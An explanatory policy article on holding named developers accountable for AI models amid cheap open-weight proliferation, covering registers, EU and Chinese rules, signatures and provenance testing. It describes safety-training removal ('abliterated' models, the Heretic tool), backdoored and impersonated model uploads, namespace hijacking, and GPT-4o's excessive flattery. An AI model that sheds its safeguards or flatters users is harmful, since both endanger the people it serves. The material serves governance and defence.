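# Trusted-Provider and Approved-Channel Models of AI Deployment: Does Naming Accountable Developers Reduce the Risks of Cheap Model Proliferation?

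## What trusted-provider and approved-channel models propose

Trusted-provider and approved-channel models are approaches to AI governance in which a known party is accountable for each powerful system. A trusted provider is a developer known to regulators or customers and accepted by them as accountable for its AI models. An approved channel is a route through which a model's developer or a government controls access to it, such as an online service open only to vetted customers. Proposals combine these in different ways. Some would have governments test the strongest models before release, while others let companies choose who gets access. All of them face the difficulty that an AI model is a set of computer files, which people who have never dealt with its developer may be able to copy and alter.

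Two releases from 2026 show the difference this makes. On June 9, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 through its own service. Three days later, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 for all users worldwide, citing a reported way to bypass the safeguards and concerns about foreign access. Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours.

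The other release came from somebody using the name Audnai, who altered GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and uploaded the copy to Hugging Face, a model host that stores models and offers them for download. Audnai advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that it no longer had the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face took the copy down in early October, but that another of Audnai's altered versions of GLM-5.3 stayed up. Anthropic could be given an order and could switch its models off, whereas Audnai is only a username. Removing the copy from Hugging Face also could not affect any copies that people had already downloaded.

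### Weights, hosting and derivative models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model without its maker's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some need specialised hardware, others fit on a personal device, and most of the capable ones are now Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

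With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send requests through an app or their own software and get answers back.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Modifying a model's weights, by fine-tuning or any other method, produces a derivative model. Redistribution means republishing a model that someone else made, often compressed so that it runs on ordinary computers. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a developer can't prevent distillation just by keeping its weights private.

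### Name, approval and route

In arguments about trusted AI, people tend to conflate three things that are separate in practice: who made a model, whether anyone has approved that maker, and who controls how users reach the model.

Z.ai is a named developer that a court, regulator or customer can find, and its shares are listed in Hong Kong. It published the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, completed its assessment on July 8. In the three weeks between, anyone could download a model that had a known maker but no approval from any American agency. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

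A developer can also have complete control of the route to users without being publicly named, as OpenAI did in spring 2024. A chatbot labelled "gpt2" briefly led a public leaderboard, and its users did not know where it came from until it turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses the episode to illustrate how a leading laboratory can test a powerful model covertly.

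Approval can attach to a developer or to a particular model. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed. A developer whose model passed could then publish its weights, leaving no control over who used the approved model. In principle, an agency could even test weights from an unknown developer, since the same weights behave the same way whoever made them.

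A developer's control over access may also end. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, as KrASIA reported. These customers are trusted partners, meaning that a developer has approved them for early or restricted access. That approval does not assess them as makers of models. After two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT License, which permits almost any reuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of security exploits. Anthropic had gone further in April by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from commercial release and offering it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026,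 *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

### The four steps

A full trusted-provider regime would work as a chain:

1. Identify the developer, so that others know whom to approach. The usual instrument is a register or a filing, in which the developer gives the authorities information about itself or its model.
2. Decide whether the developer may release the model. In the strictest version a government issues licences, official permissions without which nobody may train or release a model above some level.
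3. Control access, by keeping the weights private, checking who the customers are, watching for misuse and cutting off those who break the rules.
4. Impose consequences when things go wrong, such as fines, damages, loss of permission or loss of customers.

The steps depend on one another. A court has to be able to locate a developer before it can impose a fine. A regulator that withdraws permission after a release achieves little unless the developer still holds the only copy of the weights. A provider that controls access can also keep records of who asked for what, which can serve as evidence. The last step is supposed to influence the earlier ones, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test more carefully before it releases anything.

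Few proposals adopt the whole chain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) focuses on the decision to release a model. It proposes tiers of openness, in which developers may open a model further only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, objects to making that decision central to the system. He argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that with open weights, one organisation creates the model, a host distributes it, another team may fine-tune it, and a product builder connects it to data and tools. Each could have prevented a different part of the eventual harm, so he would give each one duties for the part it controls. He thinks a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and only if blocking it would reduce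 the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. He once wanted something like a drug regulator for software but now prefers the comparison with cars, where manufacturers certify their vehicles against public standards and drivers separately pass a test.

Part of this objection is hard to dispute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. But the objection applies mainly to step two. Buytaert still wants creators to answer for their testing and release decisions, which requires knowing who they are. He also fears rules that only the largest laboratories could meet. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made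 a similar charge of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the dominant firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

### Four risks

Whether the chain is worth building depends on which danger it is meant to reduce.

A release is careless if the developer does not first find out what the model can do, or releases it regardless of what it finds. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Meta had not promised in that framework to publish assessments, so the case is stronger evidence that outsiders could not check Meta's work than that Meta did no assessment.

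Users can deliberately misuse even the most carefully released model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. The people behind these operations were using a hosted model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can authenticate such users and block them at any time. But a person running a local copy may have no one monitoring them.

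Tampered and impersonated models harm people who thought they were getting something else. Tampering means altering a model on its way to the user, for instance by adding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Impersonation means falsely using a trusted developer's name. In May 2026 HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) exposed a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The page included a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. It showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though that count doesn't show how many people ran the program. OpenAI's reputation made the fake attractive, so a developer's name protects users only if they can check that it is genuine.

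The remaining risk is a model that nobody can recall or correct. This can happen without carelessness or malice if a flaw is discovered late. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company has no reliable way to withdraw. A host can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but determined ones can look for the file elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

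### What is cheap about cheap proliferation

In this debate, proliferation means the spread of capable models to more people. Writers who call it cheap may be referring to any of four costs, which fall on different people.

Training a frontier model still costs so much, in chips, electricity, data and staff, that few organisations can afford it, so a government could plausibly know them all. Distillation lowers the cost for developers who follow. Amodei describes it as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch, and thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

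Modifying a model costs far less than training one because it builds on the original training. Fine-tuning needs comparatively little data and computing power, and removing refusals can be easier still. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request, and Stokel-Walker describes Heretic, a freely available tool that removes a model's safety training.

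Running a model costs money every time. The largest open-weight models need several specialised processors, which the user must buy or rent, while small or compressed models run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release from access, because a researcher without the hardware may be unable to run a model that is free to download. The same expense can hold back criminals, at least those who want to operate on a large scale.

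Copying needs only storage and an internet connection.

A model can be extremely expensive to train and almost free to copy. Hardly anyone then knows who has a copy, even though the company that developed it is well known. Cheaper training would be a different problem, because it would increase the number of developers a regulator has to find.

### The proliferation argument of 2024

Edward Kembery set out an early version of this worry in a Cambridge master's dissertation of July 2024. He challenged the assumption, which he called "Big Compute", that dangerous capabilities require immense computing power. If that assumption holds, a regulator's job is fairly manageable, because few companies can afford the data centres, regulators can use the amount of training computation to anticipate what a model may be able to do, and chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. The American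 executive order and the European AI Act of that period both relied partly on thresholds of training computation.

Kembery argued that five developments, abbreviated as SHADOW, were undermining the assumption. Small models reach a given capability with less computation. Hidden models escape official notice because they fall below a reporting threshold, because their developers report them badly or not at all, or because they are in another country. Users augment existing models through prompting or fine-tuning. Decentralised processes spread the computing over scattered machines. Open-weight models spare people the cost of training.

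He expected three difficulties to follow. Regulators would know less about who had which capabilities. They would have far more targets in more jurisdictions, including old models, since somebody might upgrade one that had seemed harmless at release. And many mistakes would be permanent. His remedies included "structured access", which lets people use a model without giving them enough information to reproduce or modify it. This is close to what an approved channel now means. He did not want it applied to everything. Policymakers would first have to estimate how much each degree of access helps malicious users and how much it helps everyone else, and he thought most of that research had yet to be done.

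The dissertation acknowledges its weak points. Decentralised computing played no significant role in AI when Kembery wrote, progress on small models might have stalled, and he presented the whole picture as a set of overlapping hypotheses. Later evidence supports the part about open weights. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. By September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that when GLM-5.2 came out, security researchers voiced much the same fear as Kembery, that advanced hacking ability was becoming cheaper and easier to get.

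Kembery does not think the spread is inevitable. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in five years, and calls this too deterministic. Kembery argues that if dangerous capabilities arrive without safeguards, it will be because many people each decided to build and publish them.

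## Tying a model to a named developer

Holding someone responsible for a model requires knowing which person or company a court can serve with legal papers, and having evidence that a particular file came from them. Governments can establish a company's legal identity by requiring it to register. Registration doesn't help much with tracing files, because a company register doesn't show who uploaded a given model to Hugging Face or whether they used someone else's name.

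### Registering developers in New York

New York is about to start a register of this kind under Section 1428 of its General Business Law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The section, published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of oversight costs.

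Few companies are large frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich group can't avoid the law by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a start-up with plenty of investment and little revenue could train a frontier model without having to file. It would still have to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a way for people to contact the developer, because this duty applies to every frontier developer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

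The disclosure statement identifies the developer and lists every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for government inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the preceding five years. Beneficial owners are the people who really own a stake, even if the shares are in another name. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so one without a majority owner would have nobody to list.

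Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of developers who have filed, without their contact details.

Section 1428 requires a filing, not a licence, and nothing in it lets officials reject a complete statement because they think a model is dangerous. Some Chinese filings, by contrast, work as permission to release a model. The statement required by section 1428 describes the company rather than its models. Officials may ask for more information, but the section itself does not require a list of model names or a way to recognise the model files.

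A developer that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any assessments it owes. Over a full year the penalty would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, which has revenue just over $500 million. That is like fining a person who earns $50,000 a year about $37. The daily penalty by itself would hardly deter a company determined to conceal its owners, though the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

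Most of the companies concerned will probably file anyway, because a business with half a billion dollars in revenue is already easy to find and its absence from a public list would be conspicuous. Filing gives the state ownership information and a person whose job is to answer its questions. The oversight office is still new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, and the office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

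The register won't reveal unknown developers. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine read the law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. The law would also exclude a pseudonymous modifier such as Audnai, because its definition counts the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

### Providers and modifiers in European law

The European Union's AI Act covers far more developers. Article 3 defines a provider as any person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies regardless of the provider's revenue and includes providers of free models.

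Because many providers are outside Europe, Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and deals with the regulator's requests. It must give up the role if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. Section 1428 has no such requirement, and the contacts it calls for could be anywhere in the world.

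However, the European rule does not require a representative for a provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose such a risk. A foreign developer of a smaller open-weight model can therefore supply European users without anyone in Europe being accountable for it.

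The provider is harder to identify once someone has altered a model. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer set out two readings of the Act in December 2024. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble seems to make anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model a provider, with duties limited to the change. They preferred an analogy with the Act's treatment of high-risk systems, under which only a significant modification would make someone a provider. Removing a model's safety layers would count as significant, but standard fine-tuning would not, although everyone who fine-tuned a model would still have to test whether they had made it more dangerous.

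Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead.

This test is predictable, but it measures computation rather than the change in risk. Hacker and colleagues had already criticised a Californian proposal that would have treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer, pointing out that people can change a model's risks without a large investment. The same objection applies to the Commission's one-third threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so Audnai would almost certainly not become the provider of the altered GLM-5.3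 under this test, even though the alteration makes the copy more dangerous. The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so it has some room to treat a particular case differently.

### A register of models

New York will list companies, but McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments list the models themselves. A developer would register each frontier model before deploying it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would record the developer's identity, whether the weights were open, the model's size, its training data and computation, its security measures, and the results of any tests the developer had run.

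They did not want licensing or mandatory standards, and developers would already have most of the information. They draw a comparison with ordinary company registration, which requires a company to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf. They argue that having a named agent is often what makes it possible to sue at all.

They relied mainly on customers to get developers to comply. Businesses and other third parties would have to verify that a model was registered before using it, and developers that failed to register would face fines set as a percentage of turnover. Such a fine grows with the company, unlike New York's flat $1,000 a day. The duty on customers might work well for a bank or a hospital, which has auditors to satisfy, but it would have little effect on someone running a model at home. Even a conscientious customer who downloads weights has to make sure they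 are not a doctored copy with the same name as the registered model.

### Signatures and accounts

The standard way to check this is with a digital signature. The developer's software computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. The developer signs the hash with a secret private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone who downloads the file can compute the hash again and use the public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one the holder of the private key signed.

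The user still needs to know who signed the model. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software lets developers sign through Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an online identity, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. But someone has to check which legal person controls that address, and a thief who obtains the account or the private key can produce signatures that look valid.

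A signature also proves nothing about how a model behaves. Developers can sign dangerous models, just as criminals have signed malware. People also constantly alter open-weight models for innocent reasons. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop changes its weights and therefore its hash, so the original signature no longer applies, and the user has to trust whoever compressed it. As long as unsigned copies are common, a missing signature is a poor warning of tampering.

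Model hosts can also verify accounts, which is simpler for the public than checking signatures. The host might check that a new user controls an email address at the company's domain, then put a badge on the account's page. The badge shows who controlled the account when the host checked, but not how the model was made.

The fake OpenAI page of May 2026 shows how little imitation it takes to deceive people. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI had released its Privacy Filter, a tool for finding personal information in text, at the end of April. The real model was at openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, and the fake was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The fake page's description linked to OpenAI's own documentation. According to HiddenLayer, the text differed from the original only in telling users to run a program included with the download. The program displayed false training output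 to look like ordinary model-loading software. The function that fetched the attackers' instructions had a name suggesting that it checked the files' integrity.

The page topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names following one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits, and concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated the numbers. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it. By then HiddenLayer had also found six pages under another account with nearly the same malicious program, some of them using the names of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

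Signing would have helped here if OpenAI had signed everything in its repository and users had checked the signatures. A signature on the weights alone would have been useless, because the malicious part was a separate program. But the attack worked on people who looked at the description and the download count, and anyone careful enough to check a signature might also have noticed that the account wasn't OpenAI's.

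Checking the account name is not always enough. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the abandoned name. Software that fetched a model by name would then download whatever the new owner had put there. The researchers registered abandoned names whose models Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered, uploaded models containing a hidden program, and gained access to the computing environments where those services ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects with the same weakness. After their report in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose original authors had gone.

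Unit 42 recommends "pinning", which means writing the identifier of one exact version into the software so that the software loads only that version. Pinning guarantees that the user gets the same files as before, even if those files were bad to begin with.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

Signatures and verified accounts depend on an honest publisher. Someone who passes off another company's model as their own has no reason to sign a truthful statement about it, and many publishers leave out a model's origins altogether. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the site in January 2026. Almost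 all had a model card, a page describing the model, but the cards rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had supplied training data or feedback.

Researchers have therefore devised tests for traits that one model has inherited from another. If the weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant keeps much of its parent's numerical structure. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with samples from 37 well-known base models. On one of their measures, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

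They tested the tool on 15 real models, comparing each with eight possible parents. It found all 13 true relationships and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly matched nearly 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) similarly reports correctly identifying every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

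Heavier changes make the comparison less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-2-7b with several fine-tuned descendants. Two established weight-based measures fell sharply for some of them, but the paper's own method still gave scores close to 1. Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes a separate test designed to withstand it, while Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that their tool can catch everyone who tries to evade it.

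A tester who has only hosted access to a suspect model can't see its weights and has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave a suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts and counted how often they produced the same next word or word fragment. Because any two models will sometimes agree, they inferred a relationship only if the suspect agreed significantly more often with the possible parent than with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

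In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) identify related models by their shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They choose questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. In one example with 40 such questions, a related model gave the same answer as the original on 39 and an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

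A 1% error rate, though low for testing one suspect, is rather high for searching a whole model host. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from the original. A test with Stemma's error rates would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so more than half of the accusations would be false. Such results would help an investigator choose which models to examine more closely, but would be poor evidence for a penalty. Both tests that rely on answers also assume that the suspect's owner is not trying to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues exclude services that recognise the test questions and change their replies, and Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion out of scope.

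Distillation copies no weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal it, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting (2026)* describes how the owner of the teacher model can mark its outputs to help detect distillation. The owner subtly biases the teacher's choice of words towards a secret list, picking the biases that a student model is most likely to absorb in training. A suspect model that favours the same words has probably learned from the teacher. At the same answer quality on a set of school mathematics problems, the method's expected false-positive rate was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an earlier approach. It can't detect distillation from outputs that the owner supplied before it began marking them.

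Even a strong match can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, and reported a correlation of 0.927 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure. Huawei denied the derivation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Partly because of this episode, Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make. The tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

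The tests are most useful against a known company that denies using somebody else's model, because the company can be questioned. They help much less with pseudonymous uploads. A test on Audnai's copy would show that it came from GLM-5.3, as Audnai had advertised. That would lead an investigator to Z.ai, but not to whoever removed the safeguards.

### Anonymous previews

An unnamed model can come from a well-known developer, so a missing name is not always a bad sign. In April 2025 OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies, offered a free model called Quasar Alpha without saying who had made it. Less than two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, and Quasar Alpha turned out to be an early version of it. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-4o a year earlier.

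The secrecy did little harm because OpenRouter knew which company it was dealing with, and OpenAI kept the weights and could have withdrawn the model at any time. OpenRouter warned users that it and the unnamed developer would record their prompts, and users had no way to judge whether they trusted that developer. But a regulator with a good reason to ask could have obtained the name from OpenRouter. A law that required every model to carry its maker's name in public would end this kind of preview for little benefit. The intermediary would only need to know the developer's legal identity and hand it over when the law required.

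## Government permission before release

A government that knows who made a model must still decide how much control it wants over the release. It may ask only for information, or it may forbid the release of strong models without its consent. This table lists the designs from mildest to strictest.

| Design | Who decides on the release | On what evidence | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
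| Notification | The developer | The developer's own report to an agency | Officials can't refuse; they can only penalise a missing or false report |
| Voluntary review | The developer, after an agency has tested the model | The agency's tests | Nothing in law, since the developer may go ahead |
| Filing subject to approval | A regulator | The developer's tests, which the regulator checks | The service can't open to the public |
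| Compulsory licence | A licensing agency | An application, tests and audits | Training or releasing the model becomes illegal |

New York's disclosure statement is a form of notification. The federal government also required notification under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies training the largest models had to tell the government what they were training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

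Voluntary review gives officials access to the model itself, not just a report. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, that let the institute examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

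China requires providers of public AI services to submit a filing for government approval. A compulsory licence could go further by covering training as well as release, however the developer planned to distribute the model. No American law requires a licence for AI models, although the idea had powerful supporters in 2023.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. He also asked for independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself.

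In September, two members of that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation, which Congress did not enact. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants.

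Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors made the fullest argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in use, and capabilities spread quickly after release. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and be able to enforce compliance. Licensing was the strongest enforcement option they considered, and they were more cautious about it than Altman had been, partly because a regulator might end up serving established companies.

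Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in June that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Their main reason was that the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling, so an agency would soon have too many developers to license.

The usual reply is that an agency can look for computers instead of programmers. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It depends on the assumption Kembery called "Big Compute". If that assumption holds, a government could detect an unlicensed project or deny it chips.

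The reply holds for developers who train frontier models, but the objection holds for those who follow by distilling or modifying existing models.

A licence requirement in the United States would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2. Mozilla estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, licensing American frontier laboratories can delay the wide spread of a capability by roughly as long as the licensing process holds back a release, and only where followers depend on the licensed models. The delay may still be worthwhile if people use it to repair vulnerable software.

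### Regulating large developers

A licence for models also requires a legal definition of which models need one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in their 2025 paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should instead define which companies it covers. They proposed basing this on the scale of a company's AI work, measured for instance by its annual spending on research and development.

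They thought thresholds based on a model's training computation were becoming a poor guide to risk. Developers had learned to improve models after the main training run and to get better answers by letting them compute for longer during use. A fixed threshold could therefore miss a capable model and catch a harmless one. Such a threshold also directs attention to the finished model, but some dangers arise inside the company, for example if thieves steal the weights or staff rely on an unreleased model for sensitive work.

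Regulating uses has a different drawback. It puts the burden on the many hospitals, banks and small businesses that adopt AI, although the developer usually knows more about the model's risks. Rules for large developers would not apply to those adopters, or to universities and start-ups.

The approach depends on dangerous capabilities staying expensive. A small company that distils a strong model, or someone like Audnai, could fall below any spending threshold. New York's law combines the two approaches, with one threshold for the model and another for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also does not specify what a covered company must do. A legislature could require it to notify officials, accept a review or obtain a licence.

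### China's filing system

China regulates the service that people use, rather than the model or the size of the company. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary public chatbots.

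The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its own service. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, gives the pass marks. Staff must check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. They must also write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.
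2. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits its assessment, its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the papers, try the service themselves and pass the application to the national regulator.
4. If the national regulator agrees, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. The company must display the number to users.

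A company whose application fails must fix the problems before it can open the service. A product that only connects to a model with an existing filing goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office.

The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and, according to official reports, more than 700 by the end of 2025. That is more than one a day in 2025, so a government can evidently run such a system on a large scale. But many of the tests concern political content, and a high score on those tests is little evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack.

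The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to that public. They do not mention publishing weights. On the natural reading, a Chinese developer can put weights on Hugging Face without this approval, but anyone who uses them to run a public chatbot in China needs a filing.

### Executive Order 14409

The American government influenced releases before it had a written procedure for doing so. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

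Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but cancelled the event. According to Fortune (2026), he disliked the text and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says the abandoned draft called for a mandatory 90-day review, whereas Fortune describes a voluntary collaboration. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that companies had argued that a longer review would slow their releases.

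Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things. The first was a classified set of tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, would use the results to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". The tests concern only cybersecurity, so dangerous knowledge of biology would not make a model qualify.

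The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would together choose these customers, who would get the model before the public. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access.

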